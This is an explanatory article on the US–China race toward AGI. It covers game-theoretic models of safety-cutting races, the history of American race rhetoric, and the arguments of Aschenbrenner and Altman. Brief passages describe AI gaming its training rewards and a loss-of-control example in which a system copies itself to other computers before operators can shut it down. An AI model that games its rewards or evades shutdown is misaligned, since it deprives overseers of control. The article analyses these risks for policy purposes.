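# The AGI race between the United States and China: how American leaders came to argue for it, and the catastrophic-risk case against it

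## What the United States and China are said to be racing for

Since 2024, American officials and company heads have increasingly described competition with China over artificial intelligence as a race. They usually mean a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as skilled humans across all cognitive work. In July 2025 the White House titled its national AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race" in a clip from *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings. Critics answer that racing raises the risk of a disaster for everyone, including the winner. Others want the two countries to deter each other from trying to win, or to agree on limits. Part of the disagreement comes from people using the same words, including "AGI"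 and "race", to mean different things.

### The vocabulary

An AGI system could draft a contract and then design a chemistry experiment, each about as well as a good professional. Definitions differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and proposes a score from 0 to 100%, based on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, requires a system to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A country could therefore reach AGI under one definition well before reaching it under another, which would make it hard to declare a winner.

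In December 2026, the leading models work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) already describes the role of coding agents in AI engineering as crucial. Many researchers expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has arrived.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. While an AGI might match a good missile engineer, a superintelligence might design a missile defence that no engineer had thought of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

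Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI through a process they call an intelligence explosion, or recursive self-improvement. A model that can do a research engineer's job helps build its successor, which is a better engineer and helps build the next model sooner, and so on. The loop could also include hardware, with AI improving the design of chips and the factories that make them.

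A state that came out of this process far enough ahead might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let it dominate every rival. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of "complete world domination". In a common example, AI finds all of a rival's nuclear missile submarines and mobile launchers. The rival could then lose its power to retaliate, and with it most of its ability to refuse demands.

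None of this helps the winner if the AI doesn't do what the winner wants. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. One kind of misalignment resembles the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom fetches water exactly as instructed and floods the house. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. A subtler problem is that many different goals could lie behind the same good behaviour in training, and some of them could produce bad behaviour elsewhere. Even an aligned system can be dangerous, for example if it faithfully serves a dictator.

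Alignment researchers worry most about loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition for emergency planning. An example is a system that copies itself onto other computers before its operators can shut it down. The system need not be hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the head of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants.

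Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define catastrophic risk as the chance that one event, or several linked events, will kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad. An engineered pandemic could meet that standard, and a permanent loss of control over AI arguably could too, even if few people died.

The remaining terms come from statecraft. A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make its rival feel threatened and respond in kind, so that both end up less secure. Suppose Washington builds a large AI system to defend its computer networks. Beijing cannot be sure the system is only for defence, so it builds its own, which Washington then takes as proof of hostile intent. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that talk of a race can start this spiral by itself.

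Export controls are American rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They matter because American companies train their models on clusters of hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Chinese laboratories have far fewer. The Brookings fellow Kyle Chan recounts in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Washington relaxed its limits on sales of the H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and Beijing then imposed its own import limits to favour Chinese chip makers. On the podcast, Chan said the controls slow Chinese laboratories now but also give Beijing a reason to build a chip industry that needs no American suppliers.

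### Three contests under one word

Companies compete for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models that they run themselves, while most leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, release models that anyone can download. Price matters a lot. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast that some American firms use Chinese models despite feeling uneasy about them, because they cost 5% as much as American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model.

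Several American companies also want AGI for its own sake, and race one another to build it whatever China does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of such firms. Above a certain market size, the firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value, so a dangerous race does not require a foreign enemy.

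States compete to put AI to use, in factories as much as in armies. Beijing's "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and scientific research. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre argue that the United States has a narrow lead in the race to AGI but a more precarious position in putting AI to use. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and American security agencies lack early access to the newest American models. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) compares this contest to a marathon of diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through an economy. Arbel and Tokson, however, argue that military or economic competition in AI has no finish line. They consider a lead worth having but temporary, because rivals copy what works.

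The race metaphor best fits the contest between states to reach AGI first, and it fits only if AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race, since no level of national output ends the competition, whereas world domination would. Without that prospect, the losers could eventually catch up, and coming second would be much less frightening.

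People who speak of "winning" easily confuse these contests. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said that America would have won if 80 percent of the world used the American "tech stack", the chips, data centres and software on which AI runs. That would be a lead in market share, which can be lost again, whereas the fear about AGI is that a rival who had it could impose its will permanently. Likewise, Chinese strength in robots or in model downloads is good evidence about industry and commerce, but it is little evidence about whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first, which many critics doubt.

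### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they first reconstruct the strongest case for it so they can answer it. They define a state as racing when it makes decisions about frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, mainly to reach AGI before others. Its priorities are to avoid slowing itself down, through regulation or voluntary restraint, and to slow its competitors, for which export controls are an obvious tool.

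The argument is about national self-interest. The claim that the United States has a *moral* duty to win requires the further premise that an American victory would be much better for the world than a Chinese one.

The argument depends on four assumptions. The first is that AGI will be feasible soon; few governments would run large risks now for a technology generations away. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected dates have since moved closer.

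AGI must also give a decisive strategic advantage to whoever controls it while competitors do not. The argument is that AGI would automate most or all labour, and that large groups of AGI systems working together would then speed up economic growth and invention, and perhaps improve a government's decisions. That economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. If any of these steps is weak, the leader may become rich without becoming dominant. The advantage also depends on control, so a state that builds AGI but cannot control it gains none.

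The case for racing also assumes that national security and prosperity depend on who holds the advantage. American proponents mostly fear that an authoritarian state would use it to rule the world indefinitely, abolishing free elections and entrenching totalitarian control of the population. Even a rival with more modest aims would be a grave threat with such power. But an official in Beijing who believes that AGI brings dominance has much the same reason to fear an American lead.

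The last assumption is that another actor is already racing or is likely to start. If not, a country can take its time. This is the easiest of the four assumptions to check against present evidence. It is also the one that American policy could make true, since a visible American sprint might persuade China to begin its own.

Many proponents concede that AGI could be dangerous but give three supporting arguments for hurrying anyway. The simplest is that aligned AGI in good hands could cure diseases, counteract ageing and raise incomes, and that, other things being equal, people gain more if these benefits come early.

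The less obvious argument is that safety researchers may be able to learn to align powerful AI only by working with it. They need advanced models to study, because a technique that works on a weak system may fail on a stronger one. They may also need such models to help do the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful systems, but it disbanded the team in charge in 2024. If safety research does depend on advanced models, slowing AI development also slows safety research, and the delay does little to make AI safer.

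Finally, proponents appeal to the intelligence explosion, which supports the assumptions about both feasibility and dominance. Once AI speeds up AI research, AGI may arrive sooner than past trends suggest, and a head start of a few months could grow into a lead that no rival can close. Arbel and Tokson are sceptical. They argue that diminishing returns are the norm in technology and that hardware and electricity are likely to become the bottleneck. Unless self-improvement is exponential, a rival whose systems began improving themselves later would soon catch up.

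### The prisoner's dilemma

On this view, each government has a reason to race even if both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, includes a military scenario in which two rival states are developing drones that can kill without human confirmation. If both accept a strict, verifiable limit, they keep rough parity and reduce the chance of accidental escalation. If only one holds back, the other gains a decisive edge in the air. If neither does, both spend heavily on a dangerous arms race.

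The reasoning in the drone example also applies to AGI. From Washington's point of view, if China holds back, racing promises dominance, which proponents rank above parity. If China races, holding back means submission, while racing offers at least a chance of avoiding it. Racing looks better in both cases, and Beijing can reason the same way. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), most criticism of a proposed moratorium on superintelligence follows this argument: both states might be better off if both stopped, but each has an incentive to continue.

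The conclusion follows from the ranking of outcomes, so critics dispute the ranking. The winner may gain less than proponents suppose. A race between two reckless competitors may also be far worse for both than an ordinary arms race, because it could end with neither in control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs for both reasons. The story of the suspects also leaves out much of what states can do. The police keep the suspects apart, but governments can threaten each other, inspect each other's facilities and sign agreements that penalize cheating.

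## 2013 to 2023: the first models of an AI race and the first appeals to China

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state either races or holds back. Real developers have finer choices, such as how many months to spend testing a system before they finish it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this choice for development teams. The paper was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. Later researchers applied much the same mathematics to states.

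### How much safety a racing team gives up

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Six quantities describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random from the range between 0 and µ.
- µ (mu) is the top of that range. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When µ is small, a team can jump ahead by skimping on precautions.
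- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without a disaster if that team wins.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team, from 0 to 1.
- Δ (delta) is the gap in capability between the best team and the runner-up.

A team's score is c − s, so each unit of safety takes away a unit of speed, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

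Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. The formula follows from the runner-up's incentive to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff if it does so. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ is no larger than s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

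Suppose Team A has capability 1.0, Team B has 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so A chooses safety of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. A's score is 0.6. B could beat that score with safety just under 0.2, for a payoff just under 0.2, but B gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting A win, so it has no reason to overtake. Now suppose A raises its safety to 0.6. Its score drops to 0.4, and B can win with safety just under 0.4. B prefers that to the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. A would therefore lose the race by being more careful, even though both teams would gain if B let A be careful and win.

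With the same two teams, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves A's safety to 0.2 and raises the risk to 80%. A wider capability gap lowers the risk. If enmity stayed at 0.5 and B's capability were 0.5 or less, A could take full precautions and still win.

More teams raise the risk of disaster because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At maximum enmity, the average risk rises from 67% to 83%. More teams also raise the risk when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts corners adds danger only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win in a bigger field, so it has less reason to be careful. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners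 and they seldom win against many rivals.

The surprising result concerns information. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these average probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Bitter rivals, skill matters more (e = 1, µ = 2) | Milder rivals, skill matters less (e = 0.5, µ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

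A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so it stays careful. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but the winner is weak only when all the teams are. When capabilities are public, two strong teams that are close in capability will both cut corners. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are low, as in the right-hand column. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. They are more hesitant about secrecy because it can undermine the trust an agreement needs.

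### Luck and laggards

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore add a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

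exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1 and an 88% chance when m = 10. Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because skimping on safety is tempting only if a small gain in speed is likely to change the result. Proponents of racing often say that a head start of a few months could be decisive. If leaders on both sides believe that, they have the strongest reason to skimp on safety.

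Luck also changes the result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness (m) is high. In the case they plot, private knowledge becomes the safer of the two at about m = 6. Armstrong and colleagues had studied the extreme of decisiveness, in which the slightest lead guarantees a win.

The researchers use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of secrecy doing harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a crash programme. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness could also speed up a race. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite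 showed that the two countries were close, and President Eisenhower gave the lagging American programme new priority. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because the researchers picked one to fit each combination of secrecy and gap between the rivals.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the loser's tests are also dangerous, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. The assumption that both can cause a disaster seems closer to AI, where a system built by the second-best laboratory could also escape control.

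It is less clear that a bigger lead makes a race safer. In the 2013 model, a bigger lead reduces risk whenever capabilities are known. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers risk between mild rivals and raises it between bitter ones. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of how states deploy risky technologies, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't deploy the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

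*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the game would last. Participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and those ahead chose it less. Participants also tended to choose it after their opponent had done so. The finding comes from exploratory analysis, and how people play a game is weak evidence of how a government would act. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a country losing an AI race would respond by being careful.

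### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, the American research institute, returns to the simple choice between racing and restraint and examines when it is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

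The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating alone. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, that gain is 2. If c is 1, two restrained countries get 6 each, but either could get 7 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and end up with 5. If c is 3, accelerating alone yields 5, so restraint can hold.

Even then, restraint isn't guaranteed. With c at 3, a country whose rival is already accelerating gets 3 by joining in and 1 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest for superintelligence a trust dilemma for similar reasons. Reliable ways to check on a rival are valuable because each country would willingly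 hold back if it knew the other was doing so.

The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that one accelerating country causes all the danger. Under that assumption, a country adds no risk by joining a race its rival has already started, so it joins. In the numerical example, if a second racer raised the expected harm by more than 2, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change.

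In a repeated version of the game, the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. While AGI seems far off, this threat can keep both sides restrained, provided that both gain more from steady progress than from accelerating together. As AGI gets nearer, each side has fewer future benefits to lose, and the choice again depends on how the prize compares with the risk. This suggests that an early agreement would be easier to sustain. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

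The newest models cover firms as well as states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. Pacing, a slowdown that gives safety work time to keep up, is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This is an important qualification to the 2013 result, because not knowing each other's capabilities may calm rivals who have no agreement but makes an agreement harder to keep.

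### What the models cannot show

The models are useful for finding out which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but their results are not forecasts. The 60% risk in the two-team example comes from numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the outcomes in their payoff tables, not the exact figures.

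Some of those assumptions are doubtful. Armstrong and colleagues treat every precaution as a loss of speed, but work that makes a system follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product. Modellers also disagree about who is harmed. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which follows safe and unsafe developers over many rounds, the developer who skips safety procedures bears the risk alone. That assumption may fit a product recall, but it leaves out the main fear about AGI, that one developer's mistake harms everyone.

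Abraham and colleagues acknowledge leaving out several possibilities. A second mover might learn from the leader's mistakes and do better. Washington and Beijing might look at the same evidence and disagree about the danger. The United States may also care more about building the most advanced models and China more about putting AI to use, in which case the two are not competing for the same thing. A race model can't be used to settle that last point, because the modeller decides at the outset who is racing. Governments have to work it out from evidence, and companies with something to gain have given them plenty of advice.

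### The first appeals to China

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article highly critical of the idea. That year China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Soon afterwards, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. China's goal, though ambitious, was much broader than reaching AGI first.

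The same year, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI privately warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that his company could compete. Kanchwala (2026) summarises the magazine's account in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. Asked for evidence, Altman reportedly replied, "I've heard things." Officials looked into it and found no sign of such a project, and one later called the claim a sales pitch. The story depends on what people told a reporter years afterwards. If it is right, Altman was using a Chinese race to AGI to ask for public money seven years before the argument became common.

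The comparison is also awkward because the United States pursued the original Manhattan Project out of fear of Germany, which was further behind than it seemed. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook made a more ordinary commercial argument to the Senate in 2018. Senators had called him in after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American firms would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules. Although his argument had nothing to do with AGI, it established a pattern in which a company facing regulation at home points to a rival abroad.

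Some researchers were already worried about describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separate the risks of this language from the risks of a race itself. They accept that the language reflected real changes, including China's announced goals and companies' competition for a small pool of talented researchers. They argue that a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also look for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration.

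The distinction is useful because race talk can do damage even when there is hardly a race. The missile gap did not exist, but believing in it was enough to start an American build-up. A government that wrongly believed it was behind in AI might drop a safety rule and so set off a security dilemma. Chatham House (2023) raises a related worry that a state in an aggressive race might set aside ethical principles altogether if an advantage seemed urgent enough. Better evidence about the rival can correct a false belief, but if both countries really are racing, they will also need some way to restrain each other.

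*The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, expects an AI arms race among many countries, not just two. It compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and predicts many overlapping competitions. This view is less plausible if one AI system could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

### From warnings to export controls

In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when urging technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in a report that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." The commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. According to Transformer,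 industry insiders filled many of the commission's seats, so some members worked for companies that stood to gain.

The Biden administration introduced sweeping export controls on chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Transformer, fear of AGI was part of the motive, because some officials believed that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance. Transformer also cites *WIRED* reporting that a small group of officials did key work on the controls. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and colleagues wrote their model.

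In that model, export controls are an attempt to widen the gap, Δ. If nothing else changed, a bigger American lead would let the leader be more careful. But controls also deliberately harm the rival, which may raise enmity, e. Suppose they widen the gap in the earlier example from 0.2 to 0.3 and raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety level is then 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, the same as before. Nobody knows the real figures, but a safety case for the controls has to estimate how China will react as well as how much they will slow it down.

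Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, senior officials grew more concerned about AGI, and many in Washington came to believe it would arrive soon and suddenly. Outside government, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used China to argue against regulation, writing in a 2023 essay that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". He feared that Americans would hold themselves back, so he wanted to let companies build as fast as they could. He did not share the officials' fear of losing control of AI.

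### What AI leaders said in public

The companies closest to AGI mostly took a different position in public. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned against AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would reduce the number of competing teams by one at the most dangerous moment, much as Armstrong and colleagues had recommended. The weakness of the promise was that OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and it probably would not have accepted a Chinese state laboratory.

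Altman asked for regulation when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a federal agency to license the most capable AI systems. He also wanted the United States to help set international rules, and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. Critics suspected that licensing would help OpenAI by keeping smaller competitors out. Still, he was asking senators to restrain his own industry, whereas Zuckerberg had warned them about the downsides of doing so.

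Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did several Chinese academics, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng. The statement did not mention China or commit anyone to slowing down.

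In June 2023 Altman spoke by video to an AI conference in Beijing. He praised China's AI talent and asked its researchers to help with alignment, which he said needed the best minds from around the world. It is hard to know how much weight to give this appeal because, according to Kanchwala's summary of the *New Yorker* report, Altman tended to stress national competition to government officials and international coordination to people worried about safety. But the head of the best-known AI company could still ask a Chinese audience for help in 2023, a year before other prominent figures in American AI published essays on how to beat China.

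## 2024: American AI leaders begin to argue for winning

The first of these essays came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who had left OpenAI that spring. He had worked there on superalignment, the attempt to control AI systems much smarter than people. On June 4, 2024, he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length argument that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Transformer puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Aschenbrenner stands to profit if companies build as fast as he advises. But his argument is more complete than anything the company heads wrote that year, and most of the later debate goes back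 to it.

### Aschenbrenner and the healthy lead

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner begins his argument with military power. Superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and he thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with roughly that advantage in sensors, guided weapons and stealth beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

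Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out nuclear deterrence, the main reason great powers avoid attacking each other. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would defeat deterrence too. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He expects this within years, though someone would first have to build the factories and drones. He also suggests that superhuman hacking might be enough alone, and then a lead of a few months could be decisive.

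Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and that it could then catch up. He compared it to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. Chinese factories could already make chips with the same generation of technology as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version gave a half to a third as much performance for the money. Because making the chips is a small part of a data centre's cost, he thought China could afford the difference. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit, and over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

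Aschenbrenner (2024) thought America's main advantage was in algorithms, and that it might soon be worth as much as a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he thought spies could steal it, since someone could explain the essential recipe in a one-hour call. China could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and so get an automated AI researcher without training one. He accused the leading laboratories of treating security as "an afterthought", and his most urgent recommendation was to lock them down. This advice holds up even if the rest of his argument fails, because a laboratory can't control what precautions a thief takes with its stolen weights.

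Aschenbrenner also worried about what a dictator would do with superintelligence. Robotic soldiers and police would obey one person, removing the threat of coups and uprisings that has limited past dictatorships. He said he preferred democracy because he didn't know what the right values were and wanted a system that could experiment and correct its errors, not because American values were superior. The same reasoning counts against giving any single government that much power. Aschenbrenner admitted that anyone would be tempted to use it, and offered only the hope that America's constitutional tradition would hold.

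His argument about safety is the one that later advocates of racing have relied on most. He considers controlling superintelligence an unsolved problem and says failure could easily be catastrophic. He expects developers to need to slow down at critical moments, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving a large share of their computing power to alignment research. A country could do either and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. He concludes that the safest course is for the democracies to be well ahead.

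Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s, he argues, the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating and building a few more. Cheating on an AI treaty could bring total dominance if a lead of a few months is enough to secure it. He would negotiate once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

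The healthy-lead argument fails if the leader doesn't use its lead to work on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger gap allows more precautions, but the leader is a single team that knows how far ahead it is. American laboratories also race one another. A company two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, and it could lose the market if it paused for six months. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the final stages in a national project, which would reduce this pressure. But officials who had just spent heavily to beat China might be reluctant to stop, especially if they suspected that Chinese spies already had the weights. Six months may also be too short, since nobody knows how long alignment will take.

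An American sprint could also bring China into the race earlier, which would use up part of the lead the sprint was supposed to create. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his story is "performative", although he presents it as a description. If enough officials treat superintelligence as a matter of national survival, it argues, the dangerous race he describes becomes more likely. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper from December 2024, argues more generally that racing defeats its own purpose. Aschenbrenner thought that soaring AI revenues and trillion-dollar data centres would alert Beijing in any case. That is plausible, but Chinese leaders could see a data centre as a commercial investment, which is harder to do when prominent Americans describe it as a route to military dominance.

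Rendall and colleagues add that a race has at most one winner, and it might not be the United States. Aschenbrenner's own evidence that China can compete strengthens this objection, because the better China's chances, the more likely an American sprint is to end in the close contest he fears.

He wants to offer China his final bargain just as an American victory becomes clear, which is also when China would have the most reason to attack. In a footnote he predicts "a big incentive" to disable the enemy's computing clusters before the leader pulls away for good. Chinese leaders would also have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that could soon break it without fear of punishment.

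### Altman's two futures

Seven weeks later, on July 25, Sam Altman published an essay in the *Washington Post* called "Who will control the future of AI?" He described one possible world in which the United States and its allies develop AI and spread its benefits, and another in which authoritarian governments or movements use it to entrench and expand their power. He concluded that "There is no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*).

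Altman supported his warning with Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and with China's plan to lead the field by 2030. Both date from 2017 and are evidence of ambition, but they don't show how close China was to AGI in 2024 or whether it was trying to get there first.

He was also vaguer than Aschenbrenner about what losing would mean. He wrote that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would make companies hand over user data, spy more effectively on their own citizens and build better cyberweapons. These harms are serious and a good reason to want a lead in AI, but a country could suffer them for years and still recover. That makes them a weaker reason to accept extra catastrophic risk, which is worth doing only if coming second is close to irreversible.

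Altman asked for an American-led coalition and set it four tasks, which Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes at length. He said AI companies and the government should stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data. He wanted the country to build far more data centres and power plants, which would directly benefit OpenAI. He also wanted Washington to clarify its rules on exports and foreign investment, and said the world needed new institutions to set norms for AI.

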